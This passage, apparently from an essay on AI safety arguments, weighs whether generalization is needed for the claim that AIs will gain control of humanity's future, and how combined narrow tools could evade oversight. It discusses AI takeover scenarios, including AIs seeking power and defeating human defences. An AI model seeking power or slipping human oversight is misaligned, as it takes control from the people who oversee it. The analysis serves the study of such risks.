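Combinations of systems are a problem for Aguirre's approach. He hopes people will combine AI tools into sophisticated systems under human oversight. But several narrow tools and a coordinating program might together have all three properties, as the "group agents" in *Distributional AGI Safety* could. A regulator would therefore have to assess the whole combination, even if each tool were safe on its own.

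### How strong is the case on each side?

The best reason to think the claim is needed is the argument's conclusion that AIs will gain control of humanity's future. AIs can't get centuries of realistic practice at taking control of a civilization, and people who noticed the attempt would keep changing their defences. An AI that could do only what it had practised would probably fail at the first unexpected obstacle. Without generalization, the premise could still be true in its collective form, but it would support the conclusion much less.

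The best reason to think the claim isn't needed is that AIs could gain control without trying to take it. *AGI safety from first principles* distinguishes AIs that pursue power, either for its own sake or as a means to other goals, from AIs that gain power without aiming for it, for instance when people give it to them. Developers could train separate systems on the tasks that matter most for wealth and military strength, and companies and governments could rely on them more and more to keep up with their rivals. People might then lose control of the future even if no AI planned it and no single AI could do more than a small part of what people can do.
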